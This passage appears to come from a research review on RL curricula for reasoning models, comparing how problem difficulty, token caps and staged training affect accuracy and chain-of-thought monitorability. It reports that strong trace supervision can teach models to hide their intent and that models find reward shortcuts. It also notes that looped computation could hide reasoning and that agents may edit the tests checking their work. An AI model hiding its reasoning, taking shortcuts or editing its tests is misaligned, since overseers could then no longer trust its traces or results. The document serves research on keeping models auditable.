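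The main objection to rewarding traces is that strong supervision can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave, as OpenAI warns. OpenAI therefore avoids grading traces during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy because it expects enough such pressure to do damage eventually.

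### How large is the effect of difficulty?

The fairest comparison is within Xiong and colleagues' study, between runs that used the same small model, number of training steps and monitor. Compared with training on mixed problems under the shortest cap, training only on hard problems lowered average g-mean² by 0.15, about twice as much as doubling the cap did (0.07). Training only on easy problems made little difference. Adding instruction-following problems raised the same model's peak score by 0.08, but those runs are less comparable because they used other subjects and lasted longer. Each figure comes from a single run.

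The scores from the other studies can't be compared directly. Yan and Hewitt's average of 0.13 isn't necessarily worse than the 0.21 after hard training, because their monitor checked for hacks learned in training, while Xiong and colleagues' monitor checked for the influence of a hint in the prompt. Fu and colleagues used a different score, and Dhoot measured concealment only when the model followed a hint. To compare the effects of difficulty and reward design, researchers would need to train four copies of one model, one for each combination of easy or hard problems and a correct or flawed reward, and score them all in the same way.

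## Designing a curriculum for honest, auditable traces

Because training only on hard problems may make traces less monitorable, a developer who wants traces that an overseer can use has some reason to choose training problems carefully. The developer can set five things:

- the share of problems at each pass rate
- the order in which the model sees them
- what happens to problems the model has already solved
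- the share of problems with no answer
- the token cap

Most published curricula tune these settings for accuracy and training speed. Those curricula are still the natural place to start, because few developers would adopt one that makes the model much worse at mathematics.

### Moving from easy to hard

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, sort problems into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. They use a dataset's own labels where it has them, and otherwise the model's error rate over 20 attempts. They then draw problems at random, with probabilities that shift during training. In the Gaussian version of the method, the levels are numbered 0 to 3, and the focus at step *t* of T is

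x = 3 × (t/T)^β

Level *k* gets a weight of exp(−(x − k)²/2σ²), so β controls how fast the focus moves and σ how widely it spreads. With both set to 0.5, the shares are:

| Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| One quarter | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Halfway | 0% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three kinds of hard problems: planning how to move stacked blocks (Blocksworld), combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown) and competition mathematics (MATH).

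| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Equal shares throughout | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, worst of three settings | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The best settings did much better than equal shares on Countdown and Blocksworld, but the worst did no better on Countdown and far worse on Blocksworld. On MATH, the choice of setting hardly mattered. The headline gains therefore depend partly on picking the best of three runs.

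Parashar and colleagues warn that a model that sees too many trivial problems may learn to give short answers that skip the reasoning. That would also hurt oversight, but they measured accuracy, not what the traces contain.

Even without a schedule, a model tends to learn easier problems first. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows this with multiplication problems of different lengths. Progress was steady when the training problems covered a smooth range of difficulties, but gaps in the range led to long plateaus. A mix of very easy and very hard problems with little in between is therefore a poor choice.

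### Training in stages

In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into three sets by the pass rates of several DeepSeek models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained started with average rewards of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.17 on the three sets. When they trained on each set separately, the easiest set gave the best results.

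Their staged run nevertheless began with the middle set and a cap of 16,000 tokens. When accuracy levelled off after 1,600 steps, they switched to the hardest set and raised the cap to 24,000. The final model scored 42.3% on AIME 2024 and 89.5% on MATH-500, gains of 13.4 and 5.6 points over the starting model.

The second-stage gains are hard to attribute to the harder problems because Ji and colleagues also raised the cap on response length, stopped counting cut-off attempts as failures, and removed a term that encouraged varied outputs. The higher cap alone could have turned many failures into successes, and it made responses much longer.

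### Keeping to the middle

Many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *S²R* (2025) got its most stable results with a range of 10–70%. *DARE* (2026) adapts both the choice of problems and the training signal to difficulty, and reports better accuracy with fewer tokens.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether a model should keep training on problems of medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems and remeasured pass rates throughout, using eight attempts per problem. They updated the model only on problems whose pass rates fell within the current range. One version kept the range at 3–5 correct out of eight. Another started with easier problems and moved to a harder range whenever accuracy on a separate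 set of problems stopped improving.

| Training | Average test accuracy over three runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Middle range throughout | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 correct out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 updates at 1–3 out of 8 | 64.1% |

Staying at medium difficulty gave almost no gain over ordinary GRPO. Moving to moderately hard problems helped a little, and moving to even harder ones undid the gain. The staged version's lead was only about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, but both the lead and the drop at the last stage appeared in all three runs.

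### Generating problems at the right level

A fixed dataset can run out of suitable problems as the model improves. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, instead wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list, at any level of difficulty. Each program follows the same rule:

1. Start at level 0, the easiest.
2. Draw each new problem from a level between the current lowest and highest.
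3. After enough attempts at the highest level, check the accuracy there. If it is at least 90%, add a harder level.
4. When the range exceeds a set width, drop the easiest level.

They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while 3,600 more hours on the original data added only 0.49 points. This comparison can't separate the effect of the adjustment rule from the effect of new problems.

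A better test used the same 256 programs both with the rule and with levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20. All four models did better with the rule. However, no program got past level 12 in 400 steps, so much of the fixed range was too hard to be useful. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also found a benefit from a simpler rule, which lengthened the words in a puzzle once the model's success rate passed 70%.

The 90% threshold keeps the mix fairly easy. If the range covers four levels, three quarters of the problems come from levels where the model has already reached 90%. At a 90% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts still includes at least one failure 81% of the time, so the model can learn from most of these problems. This mix resembles the easy and mixed sets that produced the most monitorable traces for Xiong and colleagues, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test monitorability.

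Generated problems may also reduce lucky guesses, since a model is very unlikely to sort a long list correctly by chance. Such problems still need a good verifier, because models also found shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' generated train puzzles.

### What developers report

Technical reports describe quite different mixes of training problems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes removing problems that the starting model always or never solves, then filtering again during training. *MiMo* (2025) describes moving solved problems to a separate pool and drawing from it 10% of the time, because deleting them made training unstable.

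NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) first removed problems that the starting model always solved, then chose each batch so that its pass rates followed a bell curve whose centre moved steadily from easy to hard. When progress stalled, the developers measured all the pass rates again with the best model so far and built a new curriculum. In their comparison, random sampling favoured easier tasks and the model failed to learn the harder ones. The cap was 49,000 tokens. The larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same kind of curriculum and raises the cap from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens during training.

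Both NVIDIA curricula end on hard problems with a high cap. Xiong and colleagues found that each of these choices was associated with less monitorable traces, but they used much lower caps and a much smaller model, so their results are weak evidence about NVIDIA's models.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model that can run its layers several times before writing each token. Training uses pass rates to give harder problems a higher chance of extra runs. This could make oversight more difficult, because the model can do more computation without writing it down, and does so most often on hard problems.

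### The case for hard problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, argue that a developer who can afford only a few training problems should choose the hardest. They ranked the problems in a grade-school dataset by pass rate and trained models on different tenths. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
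|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle 10% | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

They explain this by how often a group contained both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34% of updates with the hardest problems but under 4% with the easiest, which the model nearly always solved. Llama, which started out weaker, got mixed results more often on every set and gained almost as much from easy problems as from hard ones.

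Many of the "hard" problems were probably not very hard. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it can't have started above 60.6%, roughly the score Sullivan and Koller measured for a Qwen model about a tenth its size. Many early failures may therefore have come from badly formatted or unfinished answers. A model can repeatedly fail a problem for these reasons and still learn it quickly.

By contrast, the hard set in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* contained competition problems that the model had failed eight times in a row. Training on these did little good, but accuracy almost always rose when the study added fairly hard problems, expanding a training set from problems solved within two attempts to those solved within four and then eight. Both studies are consistent with the view that problems the model occasionally solves are useful, and much more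 reliably so than those it almost never solves.

Other results suggest that the best difficulty depends on the model, the stage of training and the algorithm:

- In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the three easier levels of MATH scored 29.0% on level 4, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full set, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.
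- *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier problems helped more early in training and harder ones helped more after progress had levelled off.
- *QuestA* (2025) argues that easy problems can undermine reasoning, but makes hard ones more tractable by including part of the solution in the question.
- *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time using a method that doesn't depend on correct answers for its signal. Harder problems often worked better, even when the model never solved them.

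These results are about accuracy. Xiong and colleagues' hard set, made up of problems solved in 1 to 8 of 16 attempts, covers much of the range that the accuracy studies favour, yet training on it produced the least monitorable traces. The main conflict for a curriculum designer is therefore between accuracy and monitorability, though their low token cap may have made those problems harder than the labels indicate.

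### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a reasoning model with four billion parameters that writes about 11,000 tokens per mathematics problem. The developer measures pass rates with 16 attempts per problem and chooses these settings:

- **Pass rates:** Half of the answerable problems have 9–15 correct attempts, 40% have 4–8 and 10% have 1–3.
- **Order:** Training starts with the easier problems and moves towards these shares, then stops getting harder.
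- **Solved problems:** These go into a pool that supplies 10% of later draws.
- **Unanswerable problems:** These make up 10% of the training set.
- **Token cap:** Each attempt can use up to 16,000 tokens.

The table gives the likely effect of each setting. "Untested" means no experiment covered here has tested the prediction, even on another model.

| Setting | Accuracy | Length | Shortcuts | Monitorability |
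|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easier problems | Similar on average | Shorter, partly because of the cap | Fewer lucky successes (untested) | Higher than with hard problems only |
| Easy to moderately hard | Slightly higher | Little change (untested) | More lucky successes late in training (untested) | Unknown (untested) |
| Pool of solved problems | More stable training | Less risk of a sudden increase | Little effect (untested) | Little effect (untested) |
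| 10% unanswerable | Similar or slightly lower | Shorter on flawed questions (untested) | Fewer invented premises | Unknown (untested) |
| 16,000-token cap | Lower on some long problems | Shorter | More guessing if solutions don't fit (untested) | Unclear at this length (untested) |

The prediction about length has the closest precedent, since Bounhar and colleagues roughly halved the length of a similar model's responses. The prediction about pass rates and monitorability rests only on Xiong and colleagues' small model.

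GRPO should mostly preserve the proportions the developer chose. At typical pass rates of 75%, 37.5% and 12.5%, a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones 99%, almost 100% and 88% of the time. Problems at these three pass rates would therefore supply about 50%, 41% and 9% of the informative groups, close to the chosen proportions.

The solved-problem pool would have much less influence. If the model still solves those problems 98% of the time, only 28% of their groups are informative, so the pool supplies about 3% of the informative groups. Its main use is to detect and correct new failures on problems the model used to solve.

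The hardest decision is where to stop increasing the difficulty. Li and colleagues' results suggest that raising it too far lowers accuracy anyway, so a moderate limit may serve both accuracy and oversight. But Ji and colleagues' model improved in its final stage, which used hard problems and a higher cap. A developer who wants the best competition scores may therefore have to accept a stage that makes the traces less useful to an overseer.

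The cap creates a similar conflict. Raising it would let the model finish more long solutions, but could also bring back the length that the easier mix removed. Ignoring cut-off attempts, as NVIDIA does, avoids penalizing sound but unfinished reasoning, but weakens the pressure to be brief. Judging by Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results, halving the traces probably wouldn't reduce monitorability much, but the developer should check.

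Selecting problems by pass rate won't prevent shortcuts on its own. The developer should also avoid multiple-choice questions and others with easily guessed answers, and read some of the successful attempts at the hardest problems. Rewriting very hard problems backwards could produce more successes, though the rewritten problems may have answers that are easier to guess. The evidence for improving monitorability is stronger for adding a separate stage of instruction-following problems than for reordering the mathematics problems in any way.

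The developer could test several saved versions of the model with hints and choose one that is both accurate and monitorable. This would put much less pressure on the traces than rewarding monitorability during training.

### Whether the benefits would last

A mix of problem difficulties chosen at the start of training soon becomes out of date. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary GRPO run. Of the 270 that started in the middle range of pass rates, only 56 were still there at the end. Some of this movement is noise, since a problem with a true pass rate of 50%, measured over 32 attempts, would fall outside that range about 11% of the time.

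The drift towards easier problems may help monitorability, but it eventually leaves the model with little to learn. Measuring the difficulty of 5,000 problems again with 16 attempts each takes 80,000 attempts, about the same number as 39 training steps with 128 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The developer can avoid most of these by reusing attempts from training. Each new measurement also lets the developer make the mix harder, as NVIDIA does, so the pressure towards hard problems can return throughout a long run.

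Later training can also change the traces. After its first RLVR stage, *Nemotron 3 Nano* went through reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its reasoning grew longer even though the reward model judged only the final answers. NVIDIA then added a reward for shorter reasoning and answers, which cut verbosity by 30%. A developer would need to test monitorability again after such a stage, even if they had chosen the mathematics problems carefully.

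Accuracy gains can carry over between subjects. Wang and colleagues trained a model on artificial logic puzzles and raised its average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning tests by up to 10.66 points. But NVIDIA found that training on one kind of task often caused lasting damage to performance on others, so it trained on mathematics and the other tasks together.

Pass rates also mean something different on long agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time. The 50-step task looks hard, but a success probably comes from a sound method rather than a lucky guess. But an agent may be able to edit the tests that check its work, which a model solving a mathematics problem can't do. A developer would therefore need separate difficulty limits for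 agentic tasks, and the experiments on mathematics give little guidance on where to set them.
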